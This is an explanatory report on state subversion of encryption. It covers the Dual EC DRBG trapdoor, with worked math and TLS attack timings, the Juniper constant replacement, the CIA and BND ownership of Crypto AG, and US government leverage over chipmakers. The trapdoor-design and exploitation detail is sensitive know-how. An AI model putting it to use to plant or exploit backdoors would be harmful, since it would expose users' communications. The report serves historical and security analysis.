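An elliptic curve is a set of points (x, y) that satisfy a certain equation, in arithmetic that wraps around at a prime number. A rule for adding points turns any two of them into another point on the curve. Adding s copies of a point P gives the point sP. A computer can do this quickly even if s has 77 digits, but nobody has published a practical way to find s from P and sP.

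Dual EC has two public points, P and Q, and a secret state s, which is a 256-bit number. Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen (2015), in *Dual EC*, describe the basic step, where x( ) means the x-coordinate of a point:

output = x(sQ) without its first 16 bits

next state = x(sP)

Each output is therefore 240 bits, or 30 bytes, long. An outsider cannot get from the output to the state. But because P and Q lie on the same curve, some number d always connects them:

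P = dQ

Somebody who knows d and sees one full output can find the next state as follows:

1. Try all 2¹⁶ = 65,536 values of the missing bits. Each one gives a possible x-coordinate for sQ.
2. Discard the values that match no point on the curve. About half of them fail, which leaves roughly 32,768.
3. Multiply each remaining point by d. For the correct point, d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP.
4. Take the x-coordinate of the result, which is the next state if the guess was right. Compute the next output from it and compare that with what the generator really produced.

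The third step works because the order of multiplication does not matter, so the attacker computes sP without learning s. In *On the Practical Exploitability of Dual EC in TLS Implementations*, Checkoway, Fredrikson and colleagues (2014) sped up another programmer's demonstration of this search until it took 3.7 seconds on one processor core.

#### An example with small numbers

A small example uses the curve y² = x³ + 2x + 2 with arithmetic that wraps around at 17, so 18 counts as 1. If Q = (5, 1) and the secret d = 8, then P = 8Q = (13, 7).

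Suppose the generator's state is 5. It computes 5Q = (9, 16) and takes the x-coordinate 9, which is 01001 in binary. It drops the first two bits and publishes 001, or 1. It also computes 5P = (6, 3), so its next state is 6, which it keeps secret.

The eavesdropper sees only the 1. The full x-coordinate must have been 1 or 9, since the other candidates, 17 and 25, are too large. No point on this curve has an x-coordinate of 1, so it was 9, and the point was (9, 16) or (9, 1). Multiplying these by 8 gives (6, 3) and (6, 14). Both have x-coordinate 6, which is the generator's next state. The eavesdropper can now compute 6Q = (16, 13) and knows the next x-coordinate, 16, before the generator uses it.

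On such a small curve, anybody can find d by adding up copies of Q until they reach P. The real curve has about 2²⁵⁶ points, which makes that search infeasible. But whoever chooses the points can avoid the search by picking a secret number, multiplying P by it to get Q, and easily calculating d from the secret number.

### How the generator became a standard

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes the cryptographic standards that American agencies and many vendors follow. In October 2004 John Kelsey, a NIST cryptographer working on the random number standard, asked Don Johnson, a colleague on the project, where Q came from. Johnson replied that it was "(in essence) the public key for some random private key". That private key, d, opens the backdoor. Johnson added that Q could be generated in another way, but that the NSA had "kyboshed this idea" and he was not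 allowed to discuss it publicly. The other way would have made it much harder for the designers to know d. Kelsey wrote ten years later that he had not understood why this was significant.

Dan Brown and Scott Vanstone of the Canadian company Certicom described the trapdoor in a patent application in January 2005, but did not publicise it. Kelsey says that Niels Ferguson of Microsoft told the American standards committee about the problem the same year. The NSA answered that it had generated the points "in a secure, classified way" and wanted devices that already used them to be eligible for government certification. It did not object to other users choosing their own points.

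NIST published the standard in June 2006, with Dual EC as one of four generators. An appendix explained how to make new points but advised against it, and products that used them could not be certified. According to Bernstein and colleagues, this restriction had been in a draft since 2004. A vendor that wanted a certified version of Dual EC therefore had to use the NSA's points. NIST kept the generator even though it was about a hundred times slower than the alternatives and two papers had shown that its output was slightly biased.

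The United States also promoted Dual EC abroad. In 2003 its delegation objected to an entire draft from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and attached a 153-page replacement, which included Dual EC with the same points. ISO published a standard containing Dual EC in 2005.

A small revision by NIST in March 2007 made the backdoor more useful. Some software mixes extra input, such as the time, into the generator's state at each request, which often defeated the attack under the 2006 version. *Dual EC DRBG*, a Project Bullrun page by several of the researchers who studied the generator, explains that the revision removed this obstacle by updating the state once more after each request. The official reason was to protect earlier numbers if somebody stole the state, but Bernstein and colleagues describe a simpler and faster way to do that.

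In August 2007 Ferguson and another Microsoft researcher, Dan Shumow, presented the trapdoor at a cryptography conference in Santa Barbara. They said that they were not accusing NIST of planting it. That November the security writer Bruce Schneier advised people not to use Dual EC under any circumstances. NIST replied that it had no evidence that anyone had the "secret numbers" and left the standard unchanged. Most cryptographers assumed that nobody would use the generator after that, but dozens of commercial software libraries included it.

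### SIGINT Enabling and the contract with RSA

The suspicion became much stronger on 5 September 2013, when the Guardian, the New York Times and ProPublica published stories based on Edward Snowden's documents. One of the documents was the NSA's *SIGINT Enabling* (2013), a budget request for a project to make commercial products easier to spy on. (SIGINT, or signals intelligence, is the interception of communications.) The project cost $298.6 million in 2011 and $275.4 million in 2012, and the agency asked for $254.9 million for 2013.

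The request describes working with American and foreign technology companies to "covertly influence and/or overtly leverage" their products' designs. The changes would let the NSA exploit the products, while for consumers and other adversaries "the systems' security remains intact". The listed uses of the money include inserting vulnerabilities into commercial encryption systems and influencing standards for public-key technologies. The published version does not mention Dual EC or name any vendor.

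The connection to Dual EC comes from other documents. The New York Times reported that NSA memos appeared to confirm that the agency had engineered the weakness found by "two Microsoft cryptographers in 2007", who must be Shumow and Ferguson. The agency had privately called its effort to get the standard adopted internationally "a challenge in finesse". Benton's *NIST Removes NSA-Tainted Algorithm From Cryptographic Standards* also quotes the leaked documents' statement that the NSA "became the sole editor" of the NIST standard.

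#### Ten million dollars for a default setting

An attacker who gets a compromised generator into a standard still needs people to use it. RSA, an American security company, sold a toolkit called BSAFE that other companies built into their products, and Dual EC was its default generator. Menn (2013), in *Secret contract tied NSA and security industry pioneer*, reported for Reuters that the NSA had paid RSA $10 million to make Dual EC the default, citing two unnamed people familiar with the contract. The sum was more than a third of what the relevant RSA division had earned the previous year.

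RSA had been a leading opponent of the NSA's Clipper chip in the 1990s, so the report shocked many of the company's admirers. Several current and former employees told Menn that officials had misled RSA by presenting the generator as an advance in security. One person briefed on the deal said the officials "did not show their true hand".

In a reply that Princeton CITP, a technology-policy centre, reproduces and analyses, RSA "categorically" denied having a secret contract to use a "known flawed" generator. It also denied ever intending to weaken its products, but did not deny receiving $10 million. RSA said it had chosen Dual_EC_DRBG as the default in 2004, when the NSA had a trusted role in improving encryption, and had relied on NIST's judgment after the 2007 warning.

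Princeton CITP thinks RSA probably didn't know about the flaw when it signed, but finds RSA's conduct after 2007 hard to excuse. Deferring to NIST might explain why RSA kept Dual EC as an option, but not why it kept it as the default, since NIST never recommended a default and offered three other generators. In February 2014 RSA's chairman, Art Coviello, said the default had helped its products meet government certification requirements, but the same objection applies to this explanation.

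In September 2013, RSA told its customers to stop using Dual EC, after NIST advised against it and reopened the standard for public comment (NIST, 2013). NIST's *Draft Special Publication 800-90A Revision 1, Recommendation for Random Number Generation* (2014) removed the generator, and the final version followed in June 2015, almost eight years after the public warning.

### What the NSA did and what people infer

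| Claim about the NSA | Public evidence | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| It supplied Dual EC and the points P and Q | Kelsey's statements and emails that NIST released | Established |
| It blocked an open method of choosing Q | Johnson's email of 2004 | Well supported, by one participant |
| It ran a programme to weaken commercial encryption | The leaked budget request | Established |
| It paid RSA to make Dual EC the default | Two unnamed sources; RSA did not deny the payment | Credibly reported |
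| It knew d and meant Dual EC as a backdoor | Its control of the points, and press accounts of its memos | A strong inference |
| It used d to read somebody's traffic | None | Unknown |

Richard George, a former technical director at the NSA, said in 2014 that the agency wanted the generator for its own use and expected nobody else to choose something so slow and ugly. He also said he had told the standards committee that other users could have their own constants. This innocent explanation fits the NSA's reply to the committee, but it is hard to reconcile with the NSA paying a vendor to make the generator the default for its customers. It also does not explain why the agency would stop Johnson from discussing a safer way to choose Q.

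Nobody outside the NSA can prove that it kept d, because the points would look the same if someone had picked a secret number to make Q and then destroyed it. A designer who wanted to reassure users could have derived Q from a published text with a hash function, so that nobody would know d. The NSA rejected that precaution, and its budget request describes a programme for planting weaknesses, so the sensible conclusion is that Dual EC was a deliberate backdoor.

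### What it would cost to read TLS traffic

George also doubted that anyone could exploit the generator in practice. Checkoway and colleagues tested this on TLS, the protocol that encrypts most web traffic. They did not know the NSA's d, so they replaced Q in each software library with a point of their own and attacked the altered version. A cluster of 16 processors took the following times in the worst case:

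| Library | Dual EC the default? | Time to recover the generator's state |
|---|---|---|
| RSA BSAFE for C | Yes | 0.04 minutes (about 2 seconds) |
| RSA BSAFE for Java | Yes | 64 minutes |
| Microsoft SChannel, using earlier connections | No | 63 minutes |
| Microsoft SChannel, using one connection | No | 183 minutes |
| OpenSSL after a repair, if the attacker can guess most of the extra input | No | 0.02 minutes (about 1 second) |
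| OpenSSL after a repair, if the attacker also has to guess a process number | No | 83 minutes |

The differences come from seemingly harmless design choices. The C version of BSAFE sends enough consecutive random bytes to reveal a whole 30-byte output. The Java version reveals only 28 of the 32 bytes in the x-coordinate, so the attacker must try about 4.3 billion (2³²) values instead of 65,536. OpenSSL mixes the time, a counter and a process ID into each request, and every unknown bit of the counter doubles the work.

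These costs are trivial for an intelligence agency. Checkoway and colleagues estimated that the electricity for most of the attacks would cost no more than a dollar each. For some types of signature, breaking one connection also reveals the server's long-term signing key, which lets an eavesdropper impersonate the server.

The number of exposed websites may have been small. Of the 21.8 million servers that responded to an internet scan, only 720 showed the mark that the Java version of BSAFE leaves by default. The C version normally leaves no mark, so the scan could not count servers that used it. OpenSSL's Dual EC code had passed government certification, but a bug stopped it from running at all, so perhaps nobody ever used it.

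Extended Random, an unfinished extension to TLS, would have made each side publish more random bytes, which would have cut the computation needed for the Java attack by a factor of about 65,000. The US Defense Department paid for the proposal, and an NSA employee co-wrote it. Project Bullrun's *Extended Random* (2014) suggests that the agency either wrongly believed the extra bytes improved security or wanted to make Dual EC easier to exploit. BSAFE contained code for the extension, but RSA had switched it off in the versions the researchers tested.

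### Juniper and the replaced constant

Juniper Networks, an American maker of network equipment, used Dual EC in its NetScreen devices. Companies and government agencies used these devices to run virtual private networks (VPNs), which carry encrypted traffic between offices. In *Where Did I Leave My Keys* (2018), Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues reconstructed what happened by comparing dozens of versions of ScreenOS, the devices' operating system.

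Juniper added Dual EC in October 2008, apparently with two precautions. It used its own point Q instead of the NSA's, and it passed the output through a second generator, which should have hidden the numbers an attacker needs. The first precaution helps only if nobody knows the d for the new Q, and Juniper has never explained how it generated Q.

The second precaution failed because of a programming error. The second generator was supposed to fill a 32-byte block of memory, eight bytes at a time, for as long as a counter stood at 31 or less. But the routine that ran Dual EC used the same counter and left it at 32, so the second generator never started. Dual EC had also written its raw output to the same block, and the device sent that out. Several experienced researchers missed the bug at first, even though they suspected there was one in this code, and the laboratory that certified the product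 missed it too.

Another change in the same release made the attack practical. To open a VPN connection, the device sends a public random number, which had been 20 bytes long. With only 20 of the 32 bytes, an attacker would have to try 2⁹⁶ values, which is too many to be feasible. In 2008 Juniper lengthened the number to 32 bytes, which includes a full Dual EC output. Checkoway and colleagues know of no security benefit from a number longer than 20 bytes. They confirmed the attack on a real device by installing their own Q and decrypting its VPN traffic.

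In 2012 an intruder got into Juniper's source code and replaced its Q with another point. The intruder changed little else, apart from updating the expected answer in a self-test so that it would still pass. Juniper distributed the altered code in its official releases for more than three years. Anyone who had known the d for Juniper's original Q could no longer decrypt the traffic, and whoever had made the new Q presumably could.

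Juniper announced on 17 December 2015 that an internal review had found "unauthorized code". Outside researchers reverse-engineered the software within days, as Cryptography Engineering's *On Juniper Backdoor* (2015) recounts. Juniper's first repair only restored the old Q. The company promised to remove Dual EC only after the press reported the researchers' findings.

It is unclear whether the 2008 design was sabotage or a series of mistakes. As far as anyone knows, Juniper's own engineers wrote it, and the company has refused to give details. The Washington Examiner's *Documents* reported that experts thought a foreign actor was probably behind the backdoor. In 2021 Bloomberg reported that hackers linked to the Chinese government had replaced the constant, and that Juniper had originally adopted Dual EC because the Pentagon, a major customer, wanted it. Nobody has publicly proved either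 claim.

### The same method applied to chips

The NSA was already interested in trusted hardware at the time. Its budget request for SIGINT Enabling included money to "exploit foreign trusted computing platforms and technologies". Trusted computing is the older name for the field that attestation comes from. The agency could have exploited flaws that already existed, so this line does not show that it planted any.

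The evidence about encryption chips is more direct but still vague, and it doesn't establish that any chipmaker knowingly helped. The Stringer's *The U.S. Secret State & the Internet* quotes the New York Times's report that the NSA had gained access to some encryption chips, either by working with chipmakers to insert backdoors or by secretly exploiting existing flaws. The Intercept's *A Redaction Re-Visited* (2016) added that the agency had targeted "the two leading" encryption chips, a detail that newspapers had withheld in 2013. A reader's comment on Schneier's *New Revelations from the Snowden Documents* (2023) quotes a headline saying that the chipmaker Marvell disputes a claim that Cavium, which it had bought, put backdoors in chips for the American government.

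Dual EC suggests that a state could subvert a chipmaker's products without the chipmaker knowing. No court order is known in the affair, and RSA may have believed it was being paid to adopt a better product. Unlike Apple, which hired lawyers to contest the order it received, a company that trusts a government standard has no reason to object. A state could similarly induce chipmakers to use a particular generator for the keys that protect customers' data, by making it a condition of certification or paying for it to be the default. Such inducement avoids most of the legal limits on compelled assistance.

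The Dual EC case also weakens the premise that subversion has to stay secret. Experts saw the possibility of a backdoor before NIST published the standard, and it was widely known in the field from 2007, yet RSA kept Dual EC as its default for six more years. Dual EC lasted longer despite a public warning than the accidental weakness in Infineon's keys, which went about five years without one. Changing a default takes work, and NIST's approval gave vendors an excuse to wait.

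The experts could raise the alarm only because the standard printed P and Q. A constant inside closed chip firmware would be much harder to question. Attestation would not reveal a malicious constant. If an intruder changed the constant in a chipmaker's source code, as happened at Juniper, the chipmaker would sign the resulting firmware and add its hash to the approved list. A transparency log would show every customer receiving the same version, which is normally reassuring. The log would at least preserve the old versions, so investigators could later find out when the constant changed.

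Juniper's case should also worry a state considering this method. An intruder who can replace Q does not need the old d, and the American government itself used the Juniper devices. Dual EC had seemed to be what the NSA calls NOBUS ("nobody but us"), a weakness that only the agency can use, because its output looks random without d. In a chip, replacing Q would be hard if the constant were fixed in the circuit and much easier if it were in firmware.

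Vendors can make such a takeover less rewarding by avoiding generators that have a trapdoor, using separate generators for public and secret numbers, and hashing any random number before sending it out. A chipmaker's customers would still have to check that the firmware does these things, since Juniper wrongly told its customers in 2013 that the second generator protected them.

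## The covert ownership of Crypto AG

From 1970, American and West German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG, the Swiss maker of cipher machines. Unlike the NSA with Dual_EC_DRBG, they didn't have to persuade the vendor that a flawed design was sound. The operation continued until 2018, which makes it the best evidence that a state can secretly control a security vendor for decades. But Crypto AG was a small private company that began with mechanical machines, so the evidence may not apply to a modern chipmaker.

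### From a friendly understanding to a purchase

Boris Hagelin, a Swedish engineer born in Russia, made his fortune in the Second World War, when the US Army had 140,000 of his cipher machines built. After the war many governments used his machines, and American codebreakers read their messages. The wheels of his new model, the CX-52, moved irregularly, which threatened to make those messages unreadable to the Americans. William Friedman, America's leading codebreaker and a friend of Hagelin, proposed that Hagelin sell the new machine only to countries the US government approved, and weaker ones to the rest.

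Dover and Aldrich's *Cryptography and the Global South* describes an agreement made over dinner in Washington in 1951, with up to $700,000 in compensation. Crypto Museum's *Operation RUBICON*, the most detailed history of the affair, reports that American officials twice rejected the proposal because they did not trust Hagelin, who then behaved as if they had accepted it. He told them who his customers were and sent Friedman a prototype. The Americans could also threaten to ruin his sales by putting surplus wartime machines on the market.

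In 1957, with unsold stock piling up, Hagelin broke the understanding by secretly selling 347 of the new machines to countries on the forbidden list. In 1960 the CIA put the understanding in writing and paid him $600,000 for lost sales, plus $75,000 a year.

Until then, the Americans had mainly kept good machines away from certain countries. Cipher machines became electronic in the 1960s, and Crypto AG's engineers had almost no experience with electronics. The NSA designed the cipher for the company's first electronic model, the H-460, and could now supply a weak design to any customer.

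On 4 June 1970 the BND, West Germany's foreign intelligence service, bought Crypto AG from Hagelin, who was 77, for 25 million Swiss francs. That was about $6 million at the exchange rate of the time, though Crypto Museum converts it to about $7 million. Eight days later the BND transferred half the shares to the CIA. The two agencies called the operation Thesaurus and later Rubicon.

### Who appeared to own the company

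Hagelin had already hidden his ownership to save tax. The agencies kept his arrangement and added to it:

1. Crypto AG belonged to a holding company in Liechtenstein.
2. An entity run by a Liechtenstein law firm appeared to own the holding company. It had signed a transfer form with the new owner's name left blank, so whoever possessed the form was the real owner.
3. A German trustee company bought the holding company and received the form. The law firm believed that the trustee was the owner.
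4. The trustee passed the form to West Germany's federal property office, which gave it to the BND.
5. A secret memorandum gave the CIA its half. Even the trustee did not know about the CIA.

The electronics company Siemens declined to buy a share of Crypto AG, but it set up an advisory board for the firm, through which German codebreakers could influence designs. It also agreed to pose as the owner if anyone asked.

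The Germans left in 1993 and 1994 because they feared exposure, faced rising costs and were uneasy about spying on their European partners. The CIA paid about $17 million for their share and, according to The Daily Beast, did not sell the company's assets until 2018.

### Ciphers with a shortcut

The early methods were simple. The CIA and NSA agreed to rewrite instruction manuals so that different customers would learn different ideas of how to use the machines securely. The NSA also designed an "improved" CX-52, whose wheels took longer to repeat their pattern but moved in a way the agency could predict. Crypto AG advertised this version as more secure.

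The electronic machines used shift registers. A shift register is a row of cells, each holding a 0 or a 1. At every step the bits move along one place and the last one drops out as output. The machine fills the empty cell by adding together the bits from certain other cells. It then combines the output with the message, bit by bit:

ciphertext = message ⊕ output

A register with 16 cells can produce 65,535 (2¹⁶ − 1) random-looking bits before it repeats. But official messages often contain predictable phrases, and a codebreaker who guesses one can combine it with the ciphertext to recover that stretch of output. For a simple 16-cell register, 32 bits of output are enough to work out the wiring and predict everything that follows. A codebreaker who already knows the wiring needs only 16 bits to predict the rest.

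Crypto AG's machines used more complicated circuits, but they too could be broken without trying every key. In 1979 Jürg Spörndli, one of the company's engineers, found that 100 characters of known text were enough to break its flagship HC-500 series. The NSA supplied a new cipher that resisted this attack but that the agency could still break with more computing power.

Some press accounts claimed that the machines sent their secret keys along with the messages, which Dover and Aldrich call untrue. Crypto Museum knows of one exception, a voice encryptor that hid the key in the signal at the start of each transmission. With the other machines, the owners still had to intercept the messages and do the computing needed to decrypt them.

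Countries other than the company's owners could also exploit the weakness if they understood it. During the Falklands War of 1982, the Dutch navy shared with Britain its ability to read messages encrypted on Crypto AG machines, and BND veterans came to believe that the Soviet Union had also benefited from the weakness.

At first, Sweden, Switzerland and the members of NATO were supposed to get secure machines. The NSA gradually removed Italy, Spain, Greece, Turkey, Portugal and Belgium from this group, while the BND objected to selling weak equipment to allies. Some versions were made for individual customers. When Italy and Egypt found weaknesses in the H-460 in 1976, Crypto AG gave each dissatisfied customer its own cipher, and the NSA could read all of them.

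### How much the agencies read

Over 120 countries bought Crypto AG machines, according to Dover and Aldrich. Gizmodo, citing a page of a secret CIA history, reports that in the 1980s the operation supplied roughly 40% of American intelligence's interceptions of foreign governments and 90% of the BND's. Crypto Museum gives figures for how much of the intercepted traffic the NSA could read:

| Traffic | Share the NSA could read |
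|---|---|
| All intercepted cipher messages, 1977 | About 57% |
| The same, by estimate, without the operation | 29% or less |
| Messages from Crypto AG's rigged electronic machines, about 1980 | 96% |
| Iranian messages, 1988 | 80–90% |

These numbers come largely from the agencies, which were celebrating a success. Dover and Aldrich still find the main story convincing because the Germans wrote their account partly to correct the American one, and the two agree on the essentials. Bobby Ray Inman, a former NSA director, also confirmed that story. He said that during the Iran hostage crisis the agency could answer about 85% of President Carter's questions about what Iran's leaders were thinking.

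The Soviet Union and China never bought the machines. The customers included South American dictatorships that took part in Operation Condor, a joint campaign against left-wing opponents. The National Security Archive's *The CIA's 'Minerva' Secret* (2020) asks how much American officials knew about the regimes' atrocities as a result.

### Engineers and customers who found the flaws

Only a few people at Crypto AG knew who owned it. The others tried to make good machines, but managers repeatedly told them to replace their ciphers with weaker ones from outside the company.

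Peter Frutiger, the head of research and development, fixed a voice encryptor for the Syrian army, and the NSA could no longer read Syrian traffic. The chief executive dismissed him in March 1977. The NSA had opposed the dismissal because it feared what an angry former employee might reveal. In a 2020 interview, Frutiger said he had knowingly worked with the agencies and had left for reasons of conscience.

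Crypto AG's former research head went to the Swiss federal police in 1977. He told them that German and American intelligence owned the company and ordered it to build in weaknesses, according to *Fall Crypto AG* (2020), a report by GPDel, the Swiss parliament's intelligence oversight committee. The police asked the army's signals office for help, but the office did not obtain a suitable machine until 1982. A year later it concluded that it could neither prove nor rule out tampering, although the circuits did not match the user documentation.

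The owners' problem continued after Frutiger's dismissal. In 1978 the company hired Mengia Caflisch, an engineer who broke the HC-500 cipher and designed one that the NSA could not break. The company made 50 machines with her design before the agencies could stop it, and they took no further action because the buyers were banks.

The agencies then recruited Kjell-Ove Widman, a Swedish mathematics professor, as the company's scientific adviser. He weakened his colleagues' designs and had enough standing among them to explain the changes. He also reassured customers. When Argentina discovered after the Falklands War that Britain and the United States had read its messages, Widman told the Argentines that only their old voice scramblers had been insecure, and they kept buying from the company.

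Argentina already had reason for doubt, because its navy had found the HC-500 weakness in 1979. Dover and Aldrich suggest that some customers minded American eavesdropping less than eavesdropping by their neighbours. Customers also had few good alternatives. The agencies tried to manipulate rival manufacturers, and when that failed with the Swiss company Gretag, they ran a smear campaign against its products.

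### The arrest of Hans Bühler

In March 1992 Iran arrested Hans Bühler, one of Crypto AG's leading salesmen, on charges that included spying. He did not know who owned the company. The Iranians never mentioned rigged machines, and the CIA later concluded that Iran had probably wanted someone to exchange for an Iranian held in Switzerland. The BND paid the whole $1 million bail after the White House stopped the CIA from contributing.

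Bühler came home in January 1993, and Crypto AG fired him two months later, against the agencies' wishes. He began telling journalists that the machines were rigged. In March 1994 he appeared on Swiss and Austrian television and named the BND as the owner. In December 1995 the Baltimore Sun reported on the minutes of a 1975 design meeting that an NSA cryptographer had attended. Crypto AG dismissed the claims as the invention of disgruntled employees.

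By 1996, Argentina, Italy, Saudi Arabia, Egypt and Indonesia had cancelled or suspended contracts with Crypto AG. But the company stayed in business for another 22 years because customers had strong grounds for suspicion but no proof.

The proof came from the agencies' own accounts. Veterans of the operation met in Berlin in 1999 and decided to record what they had achieved. The CIA wrote a 96-page history, the Germans added their own recollections, and journalists eventually obtained both. The Washington Post and the broadcasters ZDF of Germany and SRF of Switzerland published the story in February 2020. Schneier (2020), in *Crypto AG Was Owned by the CIA*, remarked that the tampering "isn't really news" and that only the documents were new.

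### What the Swiss authorities knew

The Swiss inquiry reported in November 2020 that Switzerland's foreign intelligence service had known since the autumn of 1993 that foreign agencies owned Crypto AG and that the company exported machines with weak encryption. The service let this continue and collected technical details so that it could read the messages too. After 2001 it did so with American consent.

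The GPDel considers the Swiss authorities partly responsible for what the company did. It found the cooperation legal, since Swiss law lets the intelligence service and a foreign partner jointly use a Swiss company to spy abroad, but thought it wrong that no defence minister before 2019 had been told. Experts quoted by Swissinfo disagree about whether Swiss neutrality was violated. The lawyer Oliver Diggelmann sees a clear violation, while the political scientist Laurent Goetschel thinks the question arises only if the authorities knew.

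The Swiss intelligence service kept the secret even from other Swiss officials. After Bühler went public, the federal police questioned him and 20 other people connected with the company. Only two could describe tampering, and the police never identified the owners. The intelligence service falsely told the police that it had no evidence of foreign agencies behind the company. In 2017 the service's director refused to accept a written note about the affair.

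Swiss officials could examine the machines they bought and influence their design, and GPDel is confident that Crypto AG never sold them weak ones. Another Swiss company did sell them weak machines, and the government had to repair the damage. GPDel concludes that the government can rely only on suppliers that develop and build their equipment in Switzerland.

### Crypto AG compared with a modern chipmaker

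| | Crypto AG | Intel, AMD or NVIDIA |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Private, behind a Liechtenstein holding company | Listed on a stock exchange |
| Staff | About 180 in 1966, later more than 250 | Tens of thousands |
| Ciphers | Its own designs | Mostly public standards |
| Outside scrutiny | Mainly customers' codebreakers and, later, the press | Universities, security companies and other technology companies |
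| Changing a product already sold | Often by replacing chips by hand | Usually by a signed firmware update |

Nobody could secretly buy one of these chipmakers for the modern equivalent of 25 million francs. American rules require anyone who acquires more than 5% of a listed company's voting shares to disclose it. If a state buys shares openly, as the US government has done with Intel, customers can take that into account. But the agencies did not need to own Crypto AG to weaken its machines. The NSA designed the H-460's cipher five years before the purchase, while Hagelin still owned the company and the CIA was paying him. A state could offer similar inducements to a chipmaker.

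A larger workforce makes the secret harder to keep, but the number of employees who understand the weakened part matters more than the total. At Crypto AG, a few good engineers caused most of the trouble. A chipmaker has many more people who could spot a strange design, and it cannot hire someone like Widman to reassure each of them. It could limit how many of them see the change, for example by taking a finished component from an outside supplier, as Crypto AG took ciphers from the NSA.

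Independent research has made the method that Crypto AG used largely impractical. By the late 1980s the NSA already found it difficult to design weak ciphers that would survive academic study. If a chip claims to use a public cipher such as AES, a customer can encrypt a test message with a known key and compare the result with another manufacturer's. This test would not reveal weakened key generation or altered closed firmware, so a state would do better to use one of those methods.

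Software updates make it easier for a state to alter a device covertly. To change the cipher in one HC-500 model, a skilled engineer had to solder three new memory chips onto a circuit board, and the customer then had the chips as evidence. A chipmaker can sign a microcode patch for a single server, and the patch disappears when the machine restarts, though any surviving copy would carry the vendor's signature.

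Crypto AG sold mainly to governments, several of which had codebreakers good enough to find the flaws. Today, a company that rents a server to run its AI model probably has nobody who could do this. But a chipmaker's customers can compare firmware hashes with each other if the vendor or operator makes them available, whereas Egypt could hardly have asked Argentina whether their machines used the same cipher.

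Crypto AG's owners cared more about reading customers' messages than about profits, and the CIA put money into the company when business declined. If customers learned that a chipmaker had signed malicious firmware, its shareholders would bear the losses, so its managers also have a commercial reason to refuse that Crypto AG's managers lacked.

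## Payments, licences, shareholdings and political pressure

A chipmaker's managers could lose a great deal by helping a state against their customers, but refusing can also be expensive. The US government decides which countries chipmakers may sell advanced chips to, buys their products, subsidises their factories and has owned part of Intel since 2025. Officials can use any of these to press for things that no statute lets them demand. A company that depends on a government for licences may therefore agree to quiet requests, perhaps even to sign malicious firmware.

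### Licences with a price attached

American chipmakers need a licence from the Commerce Department to export their best AI chips to China, and the department can impose this requirement on a single company by letter, without publishing a rule. On 9 April 2025 the government told NVIDIA that it needed a licence to sell the H20, a chip designed to comply with the earlier limits. NVIDIA reported a $4.5 billion write-off and about $10.5 billion in lost sales over two quarters. The company could do little in court, because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts such decisions from most of the ordinary law on judicial review.

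In July, NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met President Trump, and the company then said officials had promised to grant the licences. In August Trump confirmed that NVIDIA and AMD would give the government 15% of their revenue from the licensed sales, and said he had first asked for 20%. NVIDIA told investors that month that officials had "expressed an expectation" of the payment but had published no regulation requiring it. NVIDIA thought it might ship $2–5 billion of H20s in a quarter, so the government's share would have been $300–750 million.

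The arrangement was legally doubtful because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the 2018 Act forbids fees for licence applications, but neither company sued. In December 2025 Trump announced that NVIDIA could sell China a more powerful chip, the H200, in return for 25% of the revenue. The following month the administration gave the charge a firmer legal basis by imposing a 25% tariff on such chips when they passed through the United States for testing on their way to China.

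Two large companies wanted the licences, so they accepted an unwritten condition that they had good grounds to challenge. But the condition cost them money and did not harm their customers' security, and the press reported it within days.

### The government's share of Intel

On 7 August 2025 Trump publicly demanded that Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, resign over ties to Chinese companies. Fifteen days later, Trump announced that Intel had agreed to give the government a tenth of the company. According to Fortune (2025), Trump recalled saying, "I think you should pay us 10% of your company."

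The government bought shares in Intel with $8.9 billion it had already promised the company, under an agreement Intel signed with the Commerce Department on 22 August (Intel, 2025). The money came from awards that SiliconANGLE (2025) puts at more than $7.8 billion under the CHIPS Act, which subsidises chip factories, and $3.2 billion for Secure Enclave, a programme to make chips for the Defense Department.

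The US government bought 433.3 million Intel shares at $20.47 each, with no board seat and no special governance or information rights, according to GovCon Wire. CRN's *Intel’s US Equity Deal* puts the stake at 9.9% and that day's closing price at $24.80, which made the shares worth about $10.7 billion. The government can also buy another 5% at $20 a share within five years, but only if Intel's holding in its chip-manufacturing business falls below 51%, which discourages Intel from selling the factories.

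The stake formally gives the government less power than an ordinary investor would have, because the Commerce Department has agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters. It does not entitle officials to see firmware or instruct engineers. Any influence is informal, and arises because Intel's largest shareholder also regulates its exports and buys its chips. The government also now has money at risk, since its stake would lose more than $5 billion in value if a firmware scandal halved Intel's share price from its August 2025 level.

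Subsidies can give officials more regular leverage than shares, because officials can hold back the next payment. A company can decline a subsidy at the start, but will find that much harder once it has half-built a factory. Intel (2025) disclosed an amendment to its grant agreement on 27 August, and Reuters reported that the amendment removed earlier project milestones and gave Intel about $5.7 billion sooner than planned. The government therefore gave up the option of withholding that money as it gained a shareholding in the company.

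### Contracts, clearances and emergency powers

A company can refuse or lose a government contract without breaking the law, so procurement pressure works best on vendors that rely on a few large official customers. The NSA's $10 million payment mattered to RSA but would hardly matter to NVIDIA.

A company needs managers with security clearances to hold classified contracts, and the Supreme Court held in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988) that an outside board may not normally review the merits of a decision to deny a clearance. Officials can also show a cleared executive secret reasons for a request, which the executive cannot check with uncleared colleagues. The executive can still refuse, but may have to decide with very little advice.

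The Defense Production Act of 1950 comes closer to compulsion. It lets the president require companies to accept defence contracts and fill them before other customers' orders, though most of its powers lapse unless Congress renews them. Wilful refusal is a crime, punishable by up to a year in prison and a $10,000 fine. But the regulations let a supplier reject an order for an item it does not supply, and a chipmaker could say that it does not supply malicious firmware. The government might answer that it was only ordering a different version of a normal product. A stronger threat would be to order so many chips that the vendor could not fill its biggest customers' orders.

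### What refusal cost Anthropic

Anthropic sells AI models, not chips, but its dispute with the Pentagon is a recent example of what can happen when an American technology company refuses a government's terms. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use its model, Claude, for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the Pentagon refused to accept any restrictions. In February 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that officials had threatened to use the Defense Production Act and to designate the company a supply-chain risk. He called the threats contradictory because they implied that Claude was essential and that its maker was dangerous.

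The Pentagon chose the designation, which shuts a company's products out of defence work. Anthropic sued. In August a federal court in California found that a designation under one law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech, but on 25 September a federal appeals court upheld a parallel designation under another law by two votes to one. The Next Web reported that Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer noted that the appeals court's ruling still stood in mid-November.

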